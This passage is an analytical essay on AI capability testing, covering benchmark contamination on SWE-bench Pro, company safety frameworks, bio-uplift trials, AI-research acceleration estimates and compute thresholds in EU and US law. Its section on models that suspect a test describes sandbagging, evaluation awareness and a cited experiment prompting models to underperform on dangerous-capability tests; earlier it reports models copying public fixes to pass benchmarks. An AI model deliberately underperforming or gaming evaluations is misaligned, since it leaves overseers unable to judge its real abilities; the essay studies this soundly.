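OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in place of Verified. Deng, Da and colleagues at the data company Scale AI introduced it in *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), with 1,865 problems from 41 repositories. To limit contamination, they took 18 of the repositories from startups' private code. The rest have licences that require anyone who redistributes the code to share it on the same terms, which they expected to deter companies from training on it. They published 731 problems and kept the others secret. They excluded very small changes, and the human solutions average 107 lines across four files. In Verified, 161 of the 500 problems need only one or two lines.

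Models that scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro. Pro is harder by design, so the drop does not measure how much contamination had raised the Verified scores. A school district's results also fell when it changed its test, but that new test was meant for the same grade and subject as the old one.

It doesn't even measure the difference in difficulty well. The 23% came from runs that Deng and colleagues limited to $2 of computing per problem. Without that limit, GPT-5 scored 41.8% instead of 25.9%. Removing the limit also turned GPT-5's 8-point lead over Claude Sonnet 4 into a 1-point deficit. Linking the two benchmarks would require running many models on both under the same conditions.

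Like Verified, Pro had tests that accept only one form of solution. To address this, Deng and colleagues added a list of requirements to each problem, including the names that the tests expect. When they removed these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, probably in large part because the tests then rejected correct solutions. The lists make the grading fairer, but they also spare the model some of an engineer's work, such as finding out what people want.

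People quickly began using the new benchmark for the same purposes as the old one. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, announced that it would track Pro instead of Verified on its public dashboard, partly to "ground AI safety discussions". Saturation is a good reason to change the benchmark, but a harder set of coding problems must be validated separately before it can support conclusions about safety.

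Scores on the 731 public problems then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a second audit. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 broken problems, and a separate review by engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the set was broken and retracted its recommendation. Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026) dates the retraction to July 8.

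A naive calculation puts the ceiling at 70%, but the best model had already scored 80.3%. Some of the broken problems, which the engineers put at 9.4% of the benchmark, have tests so lenient that a model can pass them with an incomplete solution. Leaving these problems out raises the ceiling to about 75%, which is still below the best model's score, so that score is ambiguous in the same way as the top score on Verified.

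VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the company Datacurve judged about a third of the automatic verdicts it reviewed on Pro to be wrong, though Datacurve was promoting a rival benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' recorded history.

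Hyrax's *63% of Top SWE-Bench Wins Were Lookups, Not Solves* (2026) describes an audit by a researcher at Cursor, which makes coding tools. Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved a public fix in 63% of the problems it passed. Its score fell by 14 points when the researcher removed the repository history and internet access. Hyrax, which also sells software, concludes that customers had "bought lookup speed, not reasoning". The 14-point drop is too small to support that. If the model had needed the lookups, its score should have fallen by 63%, which for any leading model is far more than 14 points. It could apparently solve most of those problems without help.

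### FrontierCode

The coding company Cognition built its benchmark around the standard that METR had used. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe 150 problems written by maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who spent more than 40 hours on each. A maintainer decides which faults would prevent a merge, and calls these "blockers". If $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $x_i$ is 1 when the solution meets it and 0 when it does not, the score is

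$$s = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the solution fails any blocker} \\ \dfrac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Automatic tests check some criteria, and a language model judges others, such as readability. Another model can adapt the tests to the names a solution uses, so a solution no longer fails just because it gives a function an unexpected name.

In one problem, the model has to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly did this for only the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. A user would see no difference, but if somebody later changed the function, only the first line would change. The maintainer classed this as a blocker, so the solution scored zero. On the 50 hardest problems, Opus 4.8 had the highest score, 13.4%.

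For an employer who wants usable code, this is a better criterion than passing tests. Lu and colleagues also report 81% fewer grading errors than on Pro. But that figure comes from Cognition's own analysis, and outsiders can't easily repeat it because the company keeps the problems private to prevent contamination. A stronger check would be for maintainers who did not write the criteria to review a sample of solutions blind, as METR did. They would not agree perfectly, since METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the fixes their own projects had accepted.

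Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* therefore rates that version "Not enough info". The revision gives a score of zero to runs that used the internet to find solutions, which addresses the fault Cursor's researcher found in Pro. Cognition's public leaderboard now shows FrontierCode 2.0, which Epoch AI lists separately. Scores from different versions should not be read as one series, because a change in grading can move them even if the models stay the same.

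FrontierCode may not replace Verified for every use. OpenAI wanted to know whether a model could complete software tasks on its own, because such a model might be dangerous. A program that breaks into a computer doesn't have to be tidy or follow a project's conventions. A model that writes working but ugly code would score near zero on FrontierCode, and a safety team that relied on that score would underestimate the model's abilities.

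## Capability tests as triggers in company safety frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve AI companies with policies that make their safeguards depend on how dangerous a model's abilities are. Each policy describes harms that a model might enable and links them to precautions such as filters, tighter security or a delayed release. Most tests produce scores, so a company has to infer from them whether a model has the abilities that trigger these precautions.

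### The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on July 8 and has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic scientific training to make and use known weapons. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it can substitute for the few specialists whose expertise is the main barrier to developing new weapons. The other two concern models in a position to commit serious sabotage and models that automate research in sensitive fields, including AI.

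For CB-1, Anthropic promises to keep access controls, security measures, and filters that block dangerous conversations. For the higher thresholds, it separates its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. In earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic committed to keeping its own models' risks acceptable whatever its competitors did. The company now argues that if it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

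OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI does not release a model that has one until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI then requires safeguards during development too. In May 2026, the company called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

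Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines Critical Capability Levels at which a model could cause severe harm without further precautions. Google DeepMind (2025) describes early-warning evaluations, followed by a broader assessment of the model and an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. Since April 2026 the company has also used Tracked Capability Levels in some domains.

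These policies are closer to the clinical definition of intellectual disability than to Florida's IQ cutoff, because the threshold is a condition and test scores are only evidence of whether a model meets it. Anthropic says it cannot specify in advance which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because AI is developing too quickly. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, says the framework does not describe its capability tests in detail.

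### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

If a model fails an easy test of an ability that some harm requires, it probably can't provide much help in causing that harm. Passing the test is little evidence that it can, because many other obstacles may remain.

Suppose testers think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, $D$. They choose a test that a model with $D$ would pass 98% of the time and a model without it would pass 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model that fails has the ability is

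$$P(D \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.02}{0.2 \times 0.02 + 0.8 \times 0.7} \approx 0.7\%$$

and the chance for a model that passes is

$$P(D \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.98}{0.2 \times 0.98 + 0.8 \times 0.3} \approx 45\%$$

Under the formula for inductive risk, a company that considers a missed danger 99 times as bad as an unnecessary safeguard should apply the safeguard whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1%. It can go without the safeguard if the model fails the capability test, but needs it if the model passes, even though a model that passes is more likely than not to be harmless.

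As models improve, harmless ones also start to pass. If 90% of them do, a pass raises the probability that a model is dangerous only from 20% to 21%. The test is then saturated, and the company has lost its reassurance but learned little about whether the model is dangerous.

A failed test supports the conclusion that a model cannot cause a particular harm only if the harm requires the tested ability and the testers gave the model suitable tools and enough attempts. A model's refusal to answer is not evidence of inability, since a user might find a way around the refusal.

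When their models no longer fail any of the available tests, companies tend to announce that they cannot rule out a danger. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out a Critical cybersecurity capability in its forthcoming Astra model. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments. This is a weaker claim than saying Astra had the capability, and it needs weaker evidence.

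### Virology questions and the decision of May 2025

This reasoning first led Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards in biology. The Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and its collaborators published in April 2025, is one of the best-known tests in this area. Its 322 questions, some with images, are about troubleshooting laboratory work. For each question, the test-taker must select all the true statements from a list and none of the false ones.

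The comparison group was virologists with doctoral-level expertise, who averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialities, even with internet access. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and beat 94% of them.

The scoring may exaggerate this lead. If every question had five statements and errors were independent, a person who judged 74% of the statements correctly would get $0.74^5 \approx 22\%$ of the questions right, and someone who judged 85% correctly would get about 44%. Twice the score could therefore reflect a fairly modest advantage in knowledge, though still an advantage over specialists.

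A model that failed such questions would probably make a poor laboratory adviser, so the test was useful for ruling out the danger. A high score does not show that a novice could carry out the model's advice, because the test leaves out manual skill, access to materials and the patience to repeat an experiment that keeps failing. These omissions amount to construct underrepresentation when a high score is used as evidence that a model enables harm, but they matter much less when a low score is used as evidence that it does not.

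In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, known as ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time allowed a model to be released with ordinary protections only if its abilities were far enough below the threshold for ASL-3. Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out that Opus 4 had crossed that threshold, though it had not established that it had. In one of the company's trials, novices with access to the model wrote plans that scored about two and a half times as high as those of people with only the internet.

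The evidence supported the claim. Written plans and question sets can show that earlier reasons for reassurance no longer hold, even though they cannot show that a novice would succeed. The policy required nothing more before Anthropic strengthened its protections.

The decision inference also needs evidence that the safeguards work once a company has activated them, which better biology questions would not provide. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a gap in these filters that lasted from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic did not notice the gap for eleven months and disclosed it in its August 2026 risk report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that document.

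### Novices in the laboratory

The research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial between June and August 2025 to test whether language models help novices do laboratory work. It assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models while attempting tasks that together represented a virology workflow. Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core workflow (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

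This result is too imprecise to show whether AI helped. So few people succeeded that the difference has a 95% margin of error of roughly 7.5 percentage points either way, so AI could have nearly doubled the success rate or reduced it. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest of these differences was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, and it fell just short of statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

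A second study, which Scale AI and SecureBio published in early 2026, found a much larger effect on tasks done at a computer. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without them, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The novices with models beat the experts on several question sets. Some models did better alone than novices did with their help, so the novices did not make full use of the models' knowledge even on tasks that required no laboratory work.

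The two trials used different tasks, so their effect sizes are not directly comparable. But they give good reason to doubt that success on biology questions translates directly into success in the lab. Their results also become outdated quickly. Active Site published its results about half a year after the trial ended, when stronger models were already available, and a small effect in mid-2025 does not rule out a large one in late 2026.

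### Experts and the higher biology threshold

By 2026 Anthropic no longer based its biology decisions mainly on whether models could help novices. *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that the model had probably crossed CB-1. In September Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had also crossed CB-1 but fell short of CB-2. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5, released later that month, shared weaknesses with Mythos 5.1 that limited its ability to replace scarce experts.

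Anthropic's argument for Mythos 5.2 still rests on what the model failed to do, but the work was much harder. Anthropic had teams use the model in two exercises, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare-earth elements. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was still poor at judging how novel its ideas were or which technical details mattered.

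In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the other. This is weak evidence because the same people did not attempt the task unaided. The feasibility scores are more useful because they concern a weakness that would hinder real work. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed CB-2 but asked what higher number would have changed Anthropic's mind.

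### The end of easy tests for AI research

Similarly, there were no longer any tests of AI research ability that models reliably failed. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the threshold is reached if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include the automation of research.

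When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, most of its tests of independent work were already saturated, and it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so employees who put the probability at 1% had to give the same answer as those who put it at 49%.

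METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found other problems with the survey. Anthropic told employees in the opening lines that it would use the survey to rule a higher safety level in or out, and a heading asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic then asked the five people whose initial answers implied a higher risk to clarify what they had meant, but did not ask the other eleven. If people in both groups had misunderstood the question, checking only the first group would have biased the total towards a lower risk. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this as a negative answer.

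METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought Anthropic's evidence was not enough to show this. METR based its own conclusion partly on its tests and partly on months of public use, which had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. Unlike test results, evidence from public use is not available when a company is deciding whether a model is safe to release.

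Surveys can also overstate how much AI helps. wunan, a LessWrong user, quoted a critic's summary of an Anthropic system card in which heavy users reported a median speed-up of 2x and a mean of over 3x. wunan did not believe these figures, because developers in METR's trial had overestimated how much AI helped them. Staff might therefore exaggerate everyday help in a survey, while the wording of another question leads them to understate the chance of full automation.

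In June, METR (2026) ran 38 of its own hardest tasks on Claude Mythos 5 and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, though it saw the model misread subtle instructions and make poor choices in open-ended research. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few tests of its own over ten working days.

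A more demanding test might ask a model to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that it has not seen. Research scientists do similar work, so success would mean more than fixing a bug. But failure would be less informative than on an easy test, because most human researchers would probably fail too. Failure would also be weak evidence about whether models could double the pace of progress by writing code and running experiments while people choose the ideas. METR had criticised Anthropic's February argument for leaving out that possibility.

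### Measuring a doubled pace

The policy defines dramatic acceleration more precisely than its other thresholds. Anthropic must "observe or expect" two years' progress in one, and automation must plausibly be responsible for a substantial part of the increase. If a normal year multiplies effective computing power (computing power combined with more efficient algorithms) by 9, a year at twice the normal rate multiplies it by $9^2 = 81$. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress, since experiments also need computers.

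To measure progress, Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which estimates how hard each of its benchmarks is and how able each model is. When models saturate one benchmark, harder ones can extend the scale, provided enough models have taken both. The acceleration is then a ratio of two slopes,

$$r = \frac{\text{index points gained per year recently}}{\text{index points gained per year before}}$$

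and the threshold corresponds to $r = 2$. An index is less likely to run out than a single test, but it inherits the gaps in its components. If most of them consist of problems with checkable answers, the index cannot show whether a model has good research judgment.

METR estimated $r$ for Anthropic's models since October 2025 at 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is very roughly a 40% chance that the true ratio is at least 2. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

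Even if the ratio were known with certainty to be 2, it would not show the cause. Anthropic attributed an upward bend in the index at Mythos Preview to human research advances made without meaningful help from AI, according to a quotation in an April discussion started by the Hacker News user andsoitis. Epoch AI attributed a broader acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A trigger based on the index therefore needs a separate argument about causes. To make that argument, METR had to examine staffing, computing power and internal use of AI.

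Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

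The difference between 1.97 and 2 is no more meaningful than the difference between IQ scores of 70 and 71. Reporting only which side of the cutoff the estimate fell on leaves out most of the information.

On November 9, Anthropic stated in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. A separate evaluation by METR (2026) found it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its share prospectus that the company had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) points out that both of Anthropic's statements can be true, since the first concerns a particular model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

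They are consistent, but asking whether one model has reached this part of the threshold does not fit the policy well, because the threshold concerns a company's pace of progress over a period. The word "expect" also lets Anthropic act on a forecast before any test confirms it, which is sensible for a precaution. Once the threshold is met, the policy requires an outside review whenever a risk report covers such models and omits information that readers would need to judge the report.

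### When a model suspects a test

Failing a test is evidence that a model lacks a capability only if the model tried to pass. A model that recognises a test may have a reason to fail it, just as a prisoner facing execution has a reason to do badly on an IQ test if a low score could spare his life. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging, and OpenAI lists it among the risks for which it is developing evaluations.

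In the earlier example, a dangerous model failed the test only 2% of the time, and a failure reduced the probability of danger to 0.7%. If dangerous models sometimes fail on purpose, so that they fail 30% of the time, the same result leaves a probability of

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.3}{0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.7} \approx 9.7\%$$

Even a 3% failure rate would raise the probability of danger to just above 1%, the level at which the cautious company acts. Ruling out a danger to that standard requires near certainty that the model performed as well as it could.

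A pass is harder to fake than a fail, because a model cannot produce an ability it lacks, although it may cheat or recall the answers. If a model suspects it is being tested, that therefore weakens the evidence that it lacks an ability more than the evidence that it has one. In tests of behaviour, suspicion weakens reassuring results, because a model that refrains from sabotage when it suspects an evaluation might act differently when it believes the consequences are real.

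The problem is no longer hypothetical, because the written reasoning of some models includes remarks that they may be in a test. These remarks do not show that a model has changed its behaviour because of the test or hidden any abilities, but they make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence about ordinary use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes.

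Testers can train a copy of a model to do as well as possible on a task and compare its results with the original's. They can also check the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects it is being tested. These methods help little if the model can hide its suspicion too. Anthropic warns in its policy on the sabotage threshold that models may get better at detecting and manipulating tests.

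### Acting on imperfect tests

The companies have a good case for acting before every test is validated. A laboratory trial takes months, and a stronger model may be on sale before it ends. Safeguards are also easier to reverse than a catastrophe. Filters do block some legitimate work, as Anthropic acknowledges for its cybersecurity filters, but the harm is usually bearable. Writing a fixed benchmark score into a policy would make matters worse if the benchmark soon became saturated or a developer trained its model to score just below the limit.

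This argument justifies adding safeguards on weak evidence but not withholding them on weak evidence, which is what critics mostly worry about. Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's judgments "a function of vibes", though he thinks most of the resulting decisions have been good. He objected to the conclusion that Mythos 5.2 had not met the AI research threshold. That conclusion came days after METR had estimated the acceleration at 1.9.

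A company can also redefine the threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz accepted the new wording for AI research but complained that the wording for novel weapons now considered only whether a model could replace scarce experts, not other ways it might help. *Section 2*, another unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that the third version of Anthropic's policy puts less emphasis on deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on overall risk. This may be better science, since a yes-or-no answer hides the uncertainty, but it also makes it harder for an outsider to show that the company has broken a promise.

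The decision remains largely with the companies. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on a risk report, although the board and an independent trust receive it and sometimes have to approve it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises that company's framework for relying on internal judgment with limited outside accountability. METR reviewed Anthropic's February report under an agreement that let the company veto publication. Anthropic did not use the veto, but it later redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about the pace of research. Houston's teachers could not check their value-added scores for a similar reason.

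A company could answer much of this criticism without tying itself to one score by writing down, before it tests a model, which results would lead it to add safeguards, which would let it do without them, and which would be inconclusive. It could still change its mind if a test proved faulty, but it would have to explain why. Anthropic already suggests in its policy that earlier or more measurable thresholds, with less demanding precautions, might be sensible for AI research. The May 2025 decision had that structure, because the company had to show that a model was far enough from the danger and strengthened the safeguards when it could not.

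## Laws that classify AI models by capability

Lawmakers cannot change a threshold as easily as a company can change its own. They need a rule that developers can apply before they know much about a model and that courts can enforce. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 combines benchmarks with a count of the operations used in training. A bill in the US Congress would ban some models based on how they compare with people.

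### Article 51 of the EU AI Act

The Act originally covered only AI systems with a specific purpose, such as sorting job applications. As LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains, lawmakers added a section on general-purpose models after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. These models have no single use that could determine their risk, so the Act's criteria are what a model can do and how widely people use it.

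Every provider of such a model has some basic duties. If the model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Article 51 gives two ways for a model to reach that status:

- It has "high-impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks.
- The European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

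The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes that a model has them if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks. It may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof.

For its own decisions, the Commission has to consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII:

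1. the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts)
2. the quality or size of the training data
3. the amount of training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost and energy
4. the kinds of input and output the model handles
5. benchmarks and evaluations of its capabilities, including its autonomy and its ability to learn new tasks
6. its reach in the EU market, presumed to be high at 10,000 registered business users
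7. the number of registered end users

Only the fifth criterion provides direct evidence of ability. The last two concern reach, so a fairly weak model could qualify if many people depend on it. The Annex does not set weights for the criteria or a passing score for any benchmark.

The Commission can change the compute threshold, add benchmarks and indicators, and update the Annex through delegated acts, a kind of secondary legislation. When the duties for these models began to apply in August 2025, it had not designated any benchmark. Its July 2025 guidelines discussed at length how to count training operations, and treated $10^{23}$ operations as a sign that a model able to generate text, speech, images or video is general-purpose. A developer could classify its model at that time without testing it.

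### Whether benchmarks are fit for regulation

Choosing a benchmark would have been difficult. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarks, and concluded that benchmarks are currently "ill-suited to single-handedly (or primarily) carry the burden" of the assurances policymakers want. They work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre but wrote in their own names, so the paper is not official advice.

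Many of these faults would matter to any user. In one case, an image classifier seemed good at finding collapsed lungs on X-rays but was actually recognising the chest drains that doctors insert to treat them. Its performance fell by more than 20% when researchers removed the images with drains. Documentation is often poor too. A separate study found that only four of 24 leading language model benchmarks came with scripts for reproducing the results. A provider would need such scripts to dispute its model's classification.

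Regulation also gives developers a reason to want low scores, because under Article 51 a high score brings extra duties. Eriksson and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while performing normally on harmless ones. The experiment shows that a developer could hide an ability this way, but it doesn't show that any has. A developer would struggle to report a low score to the Commission on a benchmark where it advertises a high one, but this protection is weaker for tests of dangerous capabilities because few companies use them to sell a model.

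A benchmark could also become obsolete before the act designating it takes effect. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro after less than five months. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object to a delegated act under Article 51, and either can extend that period by another three.

Eriksson and colleagues began their review with well-cited critiques, followed the citations to others, and kept only works that were mainly about the problems of benchmarks. This is a sensible way to catalogue faults, but it cannot show how common they are. The researchers do not ask regulators to give up on benchmarks, but want standard methods for assessing whether a benchmark is trustworthy for a particular use. They want these because citation counts are a bad guide, since a benchmark may be famous only because its creators introduced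 it alongside a popular model.

### Why lawmakers count training operations

Training compute avoids many of these problems. A developer can estimate it before training begins, nobody has to write or protect any questions, and a model cannot lower it by underperforming. For a typical language model, the total number of operations is roughly

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) processed in training. With 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the total is $9 \times 10^{24}$, just under the EU's threshold. With 17 trillion tokens it is $1.02 \times 10^{25}$, just over.

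Compute is a reasonable proxy because larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. The Act's preamble calls it one of the relevant approximations of capability at the time the law took effect. Using compute also spares small developers, because few universities or start-ups can afford a run of $10^{25}$ operations. Such a run would take 29 days on 10,000 chips that each sustain $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second.

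American legislators have also often used compute thresholds. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces the thresholds in US bills to President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, which used $10^{26}$ operations to decide which developers had to report to the government. S. 2938, a Senate bill of 2025, uses the same figure to define "advanced" AI, according to the summary site CongressDocket, but would apply it to a federal testing programme. A rough threshold is good enough when the consequence is a report, but legislators who impose heavier obligations need to justify the figure anew rather than copy it from an earlier law.

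### How compute drifts from capability

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of $a$ each year, the compute needed after $t$ years to match a model that once took $10^{25}$ operations is

$$C(t) = \frac{10^{25}}{a^t}$$

If $a$ is 3, the figure after three years is about $3.7 \times 10^{23}$. A developer could then use less than 4% of the compute to build a model as capable as one the law covered three years earlier, and stay well below the threshold.

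Chips get cheaper and the largest training runs grow. Once the leading models take $10^{27}$ operations to train, a new model trained with $10^{25}$ uses only 1% as much compute and is probably far behind them, but the Act still presumes that it matches the most advanced models. The threshold has the same weakness as an IQ test with old norms, because the same number no longer indicates the same standing relative to others.

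Whether the Commission should raise or lower the threshold depends on the threshold's purpose. A threshold meant to catch every model that could help someone make a weapon should fall as training becomes more efficient, while one meant to single out the leading models should rise as those models grow. Article 51 requires the Commission to consider both algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware, but these can be reasons to move the threshold in opposite directions.

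Some methods make a model more capable while adding little to the count of operations. Eriksson and colleagues mention techniques applied after the main training run and the use of other models to improve a new one. The Act's preamble partly addresses this by counting the operations used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data. It does not count those a model later uses to work through a customer's problem at length.

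LawAI, a legal think tank, told a Californian working group that compute thresholds are an excellent initial filter and that capability evaluations are a promising complement. Suppose five of 100 models could cause serious harm, and a compute threshold selects 20 models, including four of those five. A regulator then has to test 20 models instead of 100. The developers of the 16 harmless models pay for some unnecessary testing, and the regulator has to find the fifth dangerous model another way. The Commission's power to designate models under Annex XIII exists partly for such cases.

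### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, which has not become law. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. After the Democrats won the November elections, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that it was gaining support.

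The bill would also temporarily pause "advanced" AI, which it defines by compute. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the pause would cover systems trained with $10^{25}$ operations or more. It would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, and companies would then need a charter to build or sell such systems. The EU uses the same threshold, but the consequence under the bill is far more severe. In the example of 100 models, the developers of the 16 harmless ones would have to stop work.

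The bill defines in words which systems it would permanently ban. In an early summary by its sponsors, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Stan describes the introduced version as covering systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. A system that only matched human performance would fall under the first wording but not the second. Both versions also cover systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

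Neither the sponsors' summary nor the news reports on the bill name a test for either definition. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the new department would write the rules with advice from a scientific board. The department would have to decide which people to compare a system with, since beating the average adult is much easier than beating specialists. It would also have to decide what counts as a domain. Suppose a system is better than people at algebra, geometry, statistics and programming but worse at teaching, negotiation and management. It is better than people in four of seven domains. If the department combines the three mathematical subjects into one, the same system is better in only two of five.

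### Traits that current models may already have

The bill would also ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's examples are the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. In a November 2026 opinion piece for Reason, Del Schlangen quotes another, the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

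Schlangen objects that AI already in use has capabilities the bill lists. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models have two of these: they can get around restrictions to hack into computers, and they can automate research to build smarter AI. People could dispute whether the doubled pace that METR estimated at Anthropic is a "great" acceleration, but the bill does not qualify "automate" in that way. Schlangen concludes that, by the sponsors' description, the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current models.

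This objection is persuasive as a reading of the bill's wording. The sponsors could reply that they mean to stop those models, in which case the objection would show only that the ban reaches further than its title suggests. But Casar also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and weaker systems may have some of the traits too. Even a small model can write a message that deceives someone, so if the department took that trait literally, it would distinguish between models no better than a saturated test does.

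The vagueness is more serious because the penalties include up to 20 years in prison and, according to Schlangen, apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Anthropic can leave its own thresholds partly to judgment because a mistake leads to an unnecessary safeguard or a missing one, but a researcher who might go to prison needs to know beforehand whether a model is legal.

Banning a system for any one of several traits also multiplies false alarms. Suppose the test for each trait wrongly flags 10% of harmless systems, and the errors are independent. The share of harmless systems that would fail at least one of the six tests is

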